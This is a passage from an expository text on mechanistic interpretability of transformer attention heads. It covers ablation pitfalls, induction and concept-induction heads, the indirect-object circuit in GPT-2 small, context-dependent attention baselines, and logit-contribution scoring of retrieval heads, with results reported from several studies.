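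Path patching can distinguish whether head A influences the output only through head B, or directly while B amplifies or cancels its signal. Ordinary patching cannot separate these two cases. However, path patching gives different parts of the model different versions of the same head's output, which cannot happen in an ordinary run.

### Huang's study of GPT-2 small

Huang applied several of these standards to one of the simplest experiments in the field, zeroing one head at a time in GPT-2 small and measuring the damage. The single-author study was small, and its main run took 199 seconds on a desktop-class processor without a GPU. It deserves attention because each precaution changed the conclusion.

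The study began with an error in an existing program. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's twelve heads produces a vector r of 64 numbers, and the output matrix turns the twelve joined vectors into 768 new numbers. To remove a head, the program set 64 of these new numbers to zero. But each new number is a sum of contributions from all twelve heads, so the program deleted a small part of every head's output and left most of the chosen head's output in place. The correct method is to set the head's own 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication, which removes exactly that head's term, rʰW_Oʰ.

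To compare the two methods, Huang used a copying task in which the model sees four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and has to predict the fourth. Huang generated 200 such sequences, used 100 to choose heads, and held back the other 100. Huang measured each head's effect as the fall in the log-probability of the correct word, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. An analyst using the faulty program would have seen nothing in its output to indicate the error.

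Huang chose log-probability because accuracy can hide an effect. GPT-2 small scored 0% on sums such as "Q: 7+5=", which Huang used as a control task, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there. It answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly, and this close to the ceiling, accuracy falls only if an ablation does enough damage to change the model's top choice. The average log-probability on the copying task was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44% for the correct word. If an ablation lowered this to 29% and no other word overtook it, accuracy would stay the same. Log-probability also has a ceiling, since it hardly moves once the correct answer is nearly certain, but 44% is well below that.

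The five heads with the largest effects were three in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. Picking the top five of 144 guarantees a high average on the prompts used to pick them, so Huang measured their effects again on the 100 held-back sequences. The average effect was 0.412 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.353 to 0.474. A loss of that size multiplies the probability of the correct word by 0.66, equivalent to a fall from 44% to 29%. Huang ablated each head separately, so the average doesn't show the effect of removing all five together.

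Huang compared the five heads' effect of 0.412 nats with two sets of random draws. In 1,000 draws of any five heads, the average effect was 0.029 nats. Heads in some layers may have larger effects regardless of their function, so Huang also made 1,000 draws that matched the number of candidate heads in each layer but excluded the candidates themselves. The average effect of these draws was 0.051 nats. No draw of either kind reached 0.412 nats, so p = 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow. This is good evidence that the five heads matter on these prompts.

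The evidence that the five heads matter for copying in particular is much weaker. Zeroing them also lowered the log-probability of correct sums, by an implied loss of about 0.273 nats. This was two-thirds of the loss on copying, a gap of only 0.139 nats. Random sets of heads showed a gap at least as large often enough to give p = 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to a single larger rerun with 500 examples per task. In that rerun, the effect of zeroing the five heads again exceeded both controls, but the gap between copying and arithmetic shrank to 0.056 nats, with p = 0.274. One plausible reason for the small gap is that heads in the first layers feed everything that follows, so removing them disrupts many computations at once.

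Specificity did hold in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, where the advantage was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). The faulty and correct methods were again almost uncorrelated. But arithmetic is an awkward control because neither model can do it, so a fall in the probability of the correct answer is hard to compare with the loss of a working skill. Huang also used only zero ablation and a single split of the data, and both models belong to the same family. Huang claims an effect that replicates and exceeds matched controls, but not that the heads compute the copying function.

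### Specificity across more tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether components are specific to a task, using five models and six tasks that ranged from addition to school science questions. For each task they selected the heads and whole MLP blocks that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 prompts. They zeroed each task's set and measured accuracy on every task. With one attribution method, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set did. With another method, RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. The same test on sets of individual MLP neurons gave differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, so the test can detect specificity where it exists.

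The study shows that a set of components can be important for a task without being specific to it, but it is less clear that heads are the reason. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sets for all six tasks had 17 components in common, and 14 of those were MLP blocks. Of the three shared heads, one attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task was. The study didn't test sets made up of heads alone.

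### Recovery and sufficiency

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) scored removal and recovery separately in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. Their prompts contain a total of 200 Bs and Cs in varying proportions, followed by 50 As and a request for either "various" or "successful". Neither word is correct, but increasing the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifts the logit difference between the two words by an amount Δ. The researchers searched Pythia-410M, an open model with 384 heads, for small sets of heads that account for this shift.

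For removal, they zeroed the chosen heads at the final position and measured how much of Δ disappeared. For recovery, they replaced the heads' outputs with their averages under the opposite count and measured how closely the resulting shift, Γ, matched Δ:

removal = 1 − |Δ after ablation| / |Δ|,  recovery = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|

If Δ is 2.0 and ablation leaves 0.4, removal is 0.8. A patch that moves the logit difference by 1.5 has a recovery of 0.75. A patch that moves it by 2.5 has the same recovery, because overshooting Δ lowers the score.

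The results depended on the order of the symbols. With all the Bs first, a single head scored 0.91 for removal and 0.97 for recovery, although the shift was only 0.24. With the symbols in random order, the shift was 3.18, and about seven heads together scored 0.87 for removal and 0.82 for recovery. With the Bs after the Cs, even twelve heads reached only 0.66 and 0.76. Random sets of heads from the same layers removed between 2% and 7%.

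A recovery of 0.97 from one head does not establish sufficiency; Li and colleagues say that recovery is "not proof that the selected heads form a sufficient subnetwork". All the other heads and MLP layers are still running, and the patched output may depend on them to affect the answer. To test sufficiency in the strong sense, an experimenter would have to ablate everything outside the selected heads and see whether the shift survived. Ablating the selected heads themselves can also mislead, because disrupting the model can be enough to shrink an effect.

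Li and colleagues then tested the model on ordinary language. The model read sixteen reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, and had to answer whether one state had more support than the other. It answered correctly 77% of the time. Zeroing eight heads chosen using only symbolic prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Zeroing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and zeroing eight heads chosen on the language task lowered it by 15.2. This is strong evidence that the heads matter beyond the prompts used to find them. It doesn't identify their function, because both tasks require a yes-or-no answer and the experiment doesn't show whether the heads weigh the reports or help to write the answer.

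### How far the circuit depends on the inputs

Circuits include connections as well as components, and the connections a search finds can change with the prompts even when the task stays the same. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, showed this on a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a search algorithm called ACDC, which tests connections between components and discards each one whose resample ablation barely changes the output. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, plus a mixed condition. Running the search on three fresh samples per condition in each model produced 75 circuits.

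In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands shared on average 36.6% of their combined connections. Circuits from two samples of the same band shared only 38.5%, so the low overlap between bands does not show that the model handles rare and common words differently. When Makou and colleagues added the connections found for just one band to the core found in all five conditions, accuracy on the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as on that band. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. The heads were more stable than the connections. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the word to be copied belonged to the shared core.

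To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to apply one of two rules, copying from the prompt or using a memorised table, depending on the first token. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The choice of inputs still affected how well circuits worked on other inputs. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found with more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, the gap was reversed in four of the five models.

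How sufficient a circuit appeared also depended on which connections they left on. In the largest model, the accuracy of the shared core rose by 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of its heads and MLP layers instead of only those the search had selected. A test that keeps whole heads intact can therefore make a circuit look sufficient when it relies on connections outside the circuit.

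## How heads carry information between tokens

Attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information from one position to another, so a circuit that copies a word from earlier in the text, like those that Makou and colleagues found, can't work without attention heads. The embedding, the MLP layers, the normalisation steps and the unembedding each take the vector at one position and return a result for the same position. If every head attended only to its own position, the prediction after "John gave a drink to" would depend only on the word "to" and its place in the text. A head can't read from later positions, so information moves only forwards through the text.

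Each attention score compares one query with one key, so it relates only two positions. A single head can still relate more tokens, because its output sums over every position it reads from and the softmax makes those positions compete. Suppose a head gives token A a score of 8, token B a score of 4 and ten other tokens a score of 0. A then receives about 98% of the attention, but if A is missing from the text, B receives about 85%. The head therefore attends mostly to A when it is present and to B otherwise, although no single score involves both. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *HeadVis*, an Anthropic paper about a tool for inspecting attention heads. They don't know how often heads do this, because they had studied only one query and one key at a time.

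Heads in different layers can also relate several tokens by working in sequence. An earlier head writes information into the residual stream at one position, and a later head uses it. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and name its three types after the part of the later head that uses the information. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's query, which affects which keys it matches. In K-composition, it changes a key, which affects how well that position matches the query. In V-composition, it changes a value, which affects the information the later head passes on.

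### The induction head, step by step

The standard example of composition is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability that B comes next. For example, if each word is one token, an induction head raises the logit of "lamp" as the next word after "blue lamp near blue".

The work starts in an earlier layer with a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one just before it and copies the identity of that token. At "lamp" it adds the information that the preceding token was "blue". The induction head, in a later layer, then forms a query from the final "blue" that matches any key carrying the information "the preceding token was blue". With invented scores, the result looks like this:

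| Position | Token | What the previous-token head has added | Score from the final "blue" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | nothing useful | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | lamp | "preceded by blue" | 4 | 0.95 |
| 3 | near | "preceded by lamp" | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | blue | "preceded by near" | 0 | 0.02 |

The induction head's OV circuit copies the token at the attended position, which raises the logit of "lamp". The head finds that position through K-composition, meaning that its keys depend on the output of the previous-token head. If a researcher ablates the previous-token head, the four attention scores become equal, each position receives a weight of 0.25, and the induction head no longer favours "lamp". The previous-token head would therefore have a large indirect effect, even though it writes nothing that favours "lamp" directly. The mechanism also works for pairs of words that never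 occurred together in training, because neither head needs to store the pair.

Experiments on larger models support the account. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences from the prompt. Zeroing the output of all identified induction heads reduced the two smaller models' accuracy to chance. The largest model did much worse but stayed above chance, so either it had another way to do the task or the search had missed some of the heads involved. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, caused little or no loss in accuracy.

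### Matching sounds and whole words

Luger and colleagues found heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, that follow the induction pattern with a looser match than identical tokens. In one poem, such a head attends from "gleam" at the end of a line to the line break after "dream". Ordinary induction can't explain this because "gleam" hadn't appeared earlier.

To find out what the head matched, Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. The features came from a learned dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder's. The leading pair was a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break that follows an "ee" sound. They split the head's output in the same way and found plain copying, in which a feature for "the current token is a line break" led to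 a feature for "produce a line break". The loose matching therefore happened entirely in the QK circuit, and the OV circuit worked as it does in a literal induction head. Other heads matched words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. This evidence comes from decomposing the head's computation, and Luger and colleagues did not report ablating the rhyming head to see whether the poem's next line suffered.

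Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, used interventions to identify a related type of induction head, the concept induction head, which copies a whole word at once. A word such as "waxwing" may take three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". A literal induction head can copy the word only one token at a time, which doesn't help in translation, where the equivalent word may have a different number of tokens.

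Feucht and colleagues built a prompt from a string of random tokens followed by a multi-token word such as "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and the word's first token. In a second prompt, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They then patched one head's output from the first prompt into the second at the last random token, just before the word began, and measured the probability of the word's second token, "ax". The second prompt already contained the word's first token, so a head that carried only that token would not raise this probability. A head that did raise it was probably carrying information about "waxwing" as a whole. When they used random tokens in place of a real word, the largest effects were at most a third as large, which suggests that the heads copy meaningful units and not just any tokens several positions ahead.

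Literal induction heads attend to the token they are about to copy, while concept induction heads tend to attend to the last token of the word they are about to copy. This may be because tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the last token is the first position where heads in earlier layers can gather information from all of the word's tokens and the residual stream can represent the full word. Across the heads of Llama-2-7B, the score for copying words correlated with attention to last tokens at 0.44, and the score for copying single tokens correlated with attention to next tokens at 0.63.

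Mean-ablating Llama-2-7B's strongest concept heads made it less accurate at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Ablating its strongest token heads instead stopped it from copying nonsense but not from translating. It could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since either group of heads was enough for that. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence word for word, it paraphrased the sentence. After the same ablation, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The division between the two groups was less clear in Pythia-6.9B and weaker for single-token words. Some heads also do both jobs. One of the strongest token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B also attended to the ends of words, so it may copy whatever unit comes next.

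### A name's route through GPT-2 small

Most studies of induction isolate one or two kinds of head. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a longer chain of heads in GPT-2 small, for a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to supply "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference between the two names was 3.56.

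Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching. They replaced one head's signal along one path with its signal on a sentence that had three unrelated names, and kept the heads whose replacement changed the logit difference most. They then searched for the heads that those heads depended on. The main route runs as follows:

| Heads | Position where they act | Where they attend | What they contribute |
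|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | The information that "went" follows "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | The location of the first "John" |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | The same location, by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | A signal that steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | The name "Mary" |

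The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John. The name "Mary" moves only once along this route, when the name movers copy it to the final position. The rest of the route handles "John", because the circuit finds the answer by excluding the name that occurs twice. The circuit contains all three kinds of composition. The previous-token heads change the keys of the induction heads (K-composition), the induction and duplicate-token heads change the values that the S-inhibition heads pass on (V-composition), and the S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers (Q-composition).

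Separate evidence supports each link. The name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. When Wang and colleagues passed names through these heads' OV circuits, the input name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

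The S-inhibition heads could be passing on either the name "John" or the location where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two with sentences that changed one and kept the other. Both mattered, but location mattered more. For the induction and duplicate-token heads that supply the signal, changing the location produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name produced less than 8%. These heads therefore send a pointer to the name's location instead of the name itself.

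If the circuit excludes repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make the model choose the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the share of sentences in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, it was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of such examples without knowing the circuit.

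The full circuit has 26 heads, including some that lower the correct name's logit and backup name movers that take over when the main ones are removed. With all other heads mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This is sufficiency in the strong sense for the heads, but every MLP layer was still running, and ablating all the MLP layers after the first made the model fail. Some targeted removals also affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 in logit difference, so the account of the heads is incomplete too.

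### What an attention pattern leaves out

In this circuit, the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", but their contribution to the task is the location of the first "John". Someone looking only at the attention patterns might conclude instead that the heads were promoting "went", because the patterns show where a head reads but not what information it takes from there.

Researchers debated a broader version of this point in 2019. Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* replied to Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation*, whose experiments were described earlier. It argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to take in the whole model. Jain and Wallace had chosen alternative weights for each text separately and left the rest of the network unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter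 trained entire models to make similar predictions with different attention. When they gave the resulting weights to a simpler model, they were less useful to it than the original weights. The original weights did carry information about the task, even if other weights could also produce the predictions. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) also cites Bastings and Filippova (2020), who held that gradient-based measures of a token's influence are more reliable than attention alone.

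The 2019 papers were mostly about recurrent networks with a single layer of attention. In a transformer with many layers, attention weights can mislead for more reasons.

A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Many heads then place most of their attention on a few uninformative positions called attention sinks, usually the first token. Feucht and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at that position and rescaling the products to add up to 1. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and another token 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5. The products are 0.09 and 0.5, so the corrected weights are about 0.15 and 0.85.

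Attention to the first token can carry information, however. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) identified three heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the start of the text and appear to carry information about position from there. Value weighting can't settle such cases, because a vector's length doesn't indicate whether later layers use it.

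A harder problem is that the residual stream at a position may contain information from other tokens. Luger and colleagues found an example in a middle-layer head of Claude Haiku 3.5 that mostly attended between place names. In one text, it attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having had a real laugh, although the two words have no evident connection.

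In simpler texts, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, more than to Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended most to the one non-European country in a list. Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that listed five cities and called them all cities in one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the country's own cities. They call this same-set suppression, because the head gives low attention to items that belong together.

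The weights of the QK circuit produce this pattern. Before the head's projections, the vectors for a country and its own cities were somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the projections, the average similarity between the country's query and its own cities' keys was −0.47, compared with 0.01 for foreign cities. The pattern therefore comes mainly from low attention scores for domestic cities, which cause the softmax to shift attention to other tokens.

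The text containing "Ivory" and "a" was about a trip to Zambia. When Luger and colleagues split the attention score into features, the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. It was 0.10 when the replacement was "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, and the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27.

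Luger and colleagues traced the Zambia feature to an earlier head that attended from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and wrote Zambia features into the residual stream at "a". This is K-composition, as in the induction head, but here the token at the attended position is unrelated to what the key matched. Swapping the countries gave good evidence that the later head responds to a mismatch with Zambia. The evidence linking it to the earlier head is weaker because it rests on the earlier head's attention and what its OV circuit writes. Luger and colleagues did not report removing that head's output to see whether attention to "a" fell. Given the median of 0.27, the difference between Ivory Coast and Zambia also leaves much of the original 0.87 unexplained. Luger and colleagues regard same-set suppression as only part of what the later head does, because many of its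 strongest examples don't fit the rule.

### Separating habit from context

If a head's attention can depend on information that isn't visible in the tokens, researchers need a way to tell which heads work like this. Adler and colleagues built a baseline for each head that uses only the identities of the tokens in a text and ignores their order. For a token of type s, they measured the average attention Wₛₜ that the head pays to tokens of type t when t is present. For a new text, leaving aside repeated tokens, they rescale these averages over the types that occur in it and combine them with μₜ, the average vector that the head writes when it reads a token of type t:

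Âₛₜ = Wₛₜ / Σᵤ Wₛᵤ,  ẑ = Σₜ Âₛₜ μₜ

If only two types are present and their averages are 0.3 and 0.1, the baseline predicts weights of 0.75 and 0.25. At the final word, it predicts the same output for "the dog bit the man and" as for "the man bit the dog and". A head's deviation from the baseline is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the head's actual output and the predicted output, ẑ.

Replacing real attention with this baseline shows how much a prediction depends on context. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct next token. In GPT-2 small, the replacement raised it by 9.19 nats on prompts that required induction, 9.90 on prompts that taught a task through examples, and 2.36 on ordinary text. On random tokens with nothing to copy, the loss fell slightly.

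Adler and colleagues tested saved versions of three Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, replacing every head's output with the baseline for the 1,000 most common token types, which cover about 65% of the text. Up to around training step 100, this left the loss almost unchanged, although the models had already improved a great deal. The gap between the baseline and real attention opened soon afterwards and widened as induction heads formed. In the smallest model, a head's deviation had no significant correlation with its induction score up to step 256, but the correlation reached 0.71 as induction heads appeared.

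Adler and colleagues also ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how far their outputs on ordinary text depart from the baseline. The top twenty include three induction heads, three name movers, two backup heads from the IOI circuit, five heads that transport positional information, and three that remain uncharacterised. Previous-token and duplicate-token heads are at the bottom, so the two halves of an induction circuit lie at opposite ends of the ranking, as do parts of the IOI circuit. They suggest this is because the earlier heads apply the same rule at every position, such as recording the preceding token, before the model has computed what information it will need, while the later heads retrieve something specific to the text.

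A head can rank low and still use context. A previous-token head, for example, ranks low even though it depends entirely on word order and is essential to induction. The baseline predicts this head's attention badly in any single text, because the head puts nearly all its weight on one position and the baseline spreads the weight over several. But the ranking averages the head's output over many texts before comparing it with the baseline, and the errors cancel out in the average.

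The method also divides each deviation into a part due to unusual attention and a part due to unusual content at the attended positions. For induction heads, most of the deviation comes from attention, because the position they attend to depends on an earlier pattern. For name movers, more of it comes from content, which is consistent with these heads collecting information that other heads have already placed at a name.

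The ranking is not causal evidence, but Adler and colleagues tested a related selection of heads by intervention in Gemma-2-2B. They chose the ten heads whose average output on a task's prompts differed most from the baseline, summed those outputs and inserted the sum into a prompt with no examples of the task. The model then gave correct antonyms 79% of the time, compared with 57% when the ten heads were chosen by activation patching. When the task was naming capitals, it was correct 1% of the time with the heads chosen by deviation and 91% with those chosen by patching. Most of the heads in the two selections were different. Choosing heads by deviation can therefore find ones that matter causally, but it can also miss them.

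### Scoring heads by what they write

The same distinction between reading and writing affects how researchers find the heads that retrieve facts from long texts. In a common test, researchers hide a short statement, the needle, in thousands of tokens of unrelated text and ask the model a question about it. Wu and colleagues (2025) scored a head as a retrieval head when the token it attended to most was in the needle and matched the token the model was producing. This method works when the answer is a word that the model copies directly.

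Gema and colleagues point out that it fails when the head reads one thing and writes another. In their example, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" but writes a vector that raises the logit of "Yuki", the person whom the question asks about. A head can do this if its OV circuit transforms what it reads, or if earlier heads have already brought information about Yuki to that position. Their method, LOCOS, therefore scores the output. For each position j that the head reads from, it computes the contribution to the logit of the correct answer y:

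φⱼ = aᵢⱼ (vⱼ W_O) · u_y

Here u_y is the column of the unembedding matrix for y, and the rest of the formula is the head's output from that position. A head with an attention weight of 0.30 scores zero if its output has no component in the direction of the answer, even though a head with a weight of 0.08 can score well. LOCOS adds up φⱼ over the needle and subtracts the surrounding text's contribution, scaled to the needle's length. If a 10-token needle contributes 1.3 and the other 2,000 tokens contribute 20 in total, the 20 is scaled to 20 × 10/2,000 = 0.1, and the score is 1.2. The subtraction removes heads that favour the answer regardless of where they read. The final score is an average over questions that the model answers correctly.

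Gema and colleagues tested the rankings on six open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, using a benchmark called NoLiMa, whose questions share few words with the needle. They measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on 800 questions they had not used for ranking. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Heads ablated in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
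| None | 0.401 |
| Top 5 by LOCOS | 0.321 |
| Top 5 by Wu and colleagues' score, from literal questions | 0.406 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by Wu and colleagues' score, from literal questions | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by Wu and colleagues' score, from NoLiMa questions | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Fifty heads are about 4% of the model's 1,152. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

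Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query with its average over a sample of prompts and left the keys, values and output weights unchanged. This differs from mean ablation as defined in the previous section. The head still produced an output, but its query no longer depended on the current text, so it could not direct attention according to that text. LOCOS ranks heads by what they write, whereas this ablation tests whether their selective reading matters. The results show that the model needs the chosen heads to read selectively in order to answer, but they don't directly show that the vectors LOCOS scored carry the answer.

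Gema and colleagues tested how much the OV circuit adds to the ranking by scoring attention weights instead of logit contributions, while keeping the comparison between the needle and the surrounding text. Ablating the top 50 heads by this attention score left Qwen3-8B with a ROUGE-L of 0.148, so the comparison with the surrounding text accounted for much of LOCOS's advantage over the older score. Including the heads' output made a further difference in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B, but little difference in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1. It made the ranking more reliable across models, but not better in every one. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating the top 20 heads by attention score left a ROUGE-L of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 by LOCOS.

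The ranking could also be circular, since it selects heads that raise the correct answer's logit and the ablation then removes them. To test this, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, and performance hardly changed. These heads also had large effects on that logit, which they interpreted as coming mainly from text outside the needle. The control is useful but not decisive, because a head can also get a negative score by using text inside the needle to lower the answer's logit, much as some heads in the IOI circuit lower the logit of the correct name, and removing such a head shouldn't hurt performance.

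There is better evidence that the LOCOS heads have a specific role, since ablating them left arithmetic and the recall of stored facts near their normal level. Ablating the top 50 in Qwen3-8B also lowered accuracy on two other long-text tests. It fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires following objects as they move through a story. Across all six models and both tests, ablating LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in six of twelve cases. On MuSiQue, ablating the heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' score caused a larger drop in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1. When Gema and colleagues removed the LOCOS heads, literal retrieval also got worse in five of the six models, so the two kinds of retrieval share some heads.

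LOCOS measures only what a head adds directly to the answer's logit. The S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit would score poorly because they work by changing the queries of the name movers. Gema and colleagues compared their ranking with activation patching, which also includes effects through later layers, and found that only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B appeared on both lists. They therefore claim that the LOCOS heads matter collectively, but not that each one is important by itself.

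## Why a head's output is harder to read than a neuron's

LOCOS reduces each head's output to one number, its contribution to the correct answer's logit. An MLP neuron's output is already effectively one number, because the neuron adds a·w to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is its fixed vector. In GPT-2 small, w has 768 coordinates, but a researcher who knows w needs only a to calculate what the neuron added. The activation depends on a single dot product between the residual stream and another fixed vector.

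A head's output is r W_O, where r is the weighted average of the values. If w₁ to w₆₄ are the rows of W_O in GPT-2 small, then

output = r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + … + r₆₄w₆₄

The output can be any vector in the subspace that these 64 rows span, so both its direction and its length change with the text. That subspace has at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and the head can't write outside it.

The 64 coordinates of r are arbitrary, so a researcher can't interpret r₁, r₂ and the rest one by one as if they were neurons. If W_V is replaced with W_V M and W_O with M⁻¹W_O, for any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M, the coordinates of r can change, but the head's output stays the same because M and M⁻¹ cancel. Mixing the neurons of an MLP layer in this way would generally change the layer's output, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

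The attention score has a similar structure. Before division by √d_h, the score for query position i and key position j is xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ. This is a bilinear form, so it is linear in each stream vector when the other is held fixed. If W_Q W_Kᵀ had rank 1, the score would be one number computed from the query position times one number computed from the key position. In GPT-2 small, it is a sum of up to 64 such products.

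Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a case in Claude Haiku 3.5 where the attention score needs at least two products of a query number and a key number. The prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". "Mary" features at the query position interact with "token after 'Mary'" features at the key position. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contribute little. With a single product, they would have to contribute too. For example, if both query features supplied a 2 and both key features a 3, each of the four pairs would add 6 to the score.

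### Equal size, opposite effect

The two-coordinate stream of the earlier toy model, whose coordinates are the logits of "are" and "is", shows what the extra dimensions do to measurement. Suppose the head writes one of three vectors of the same length:

| Head's output (invented) | Length | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | +2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| (1.41, 1.41) | 2 | 0 |

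A neuron with the fixed direction (1, 0) would change the logit difference in proportion to its activation, so an activation of 2 would always add 2. An output of size 2 from the head could change the logit difference by anything from −2.83 to +2.83, depending on the output's direction. The researcher therefore has to report the direction as well as the size, and a real head's output can vary along dozens of dimensions.

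### Partial views of the output

The length of a head's output, or output norm, is still a useful filter for finding where the head wrote something large. Luger and colleagues use it to choose the token pairs whose queries, keys and outputs they then compare. The table above lists what the norm leaves out.

Direct logit attribution recovers the part of a head's output that directly affects the prediction. The researcher multiplies the output by the unembedding matrix, as if no later layer existed, and gets one number for each token in the vocabulary. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) also divides by the scale of the final residual stream, held at its value on the normal run. Because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax, the calculation also has to subtract an average, and the result depends on which tokens are averaged.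 In a multiple-choice question, a component that adds 1 to each of the logits for A, B, C and D scores zero if the average is over those four letters, but close to 1 if it is over the whole vocabulary. Lieberum and colleagues averaged over the letters because they wanted to know how the model picks an answer, not how it predicts that a letter comes next.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that places digits in a grid. One head attends to digits already placed in a group of columns. When a digit appears in one of those columns, the head's output lowers that digit's logit for every cell of the column and slightly raises it for the other columns in the group. A neuron can also lower some logits and raise others, but always in the same proportions, whereas this head suppresses different digits in different columns depending on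 where digits have been placed.

The assumption that no later layer interferes can fail badly. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model in which later heads erase an early head's output. Nearly all of that output remained in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote roughly its negative and reduced the remaining fraction to 0.12. When they kept the early head's output from reaching those six heads' values, the fraction remaining was 0.91, so the six heads were responding to what the early head had written.

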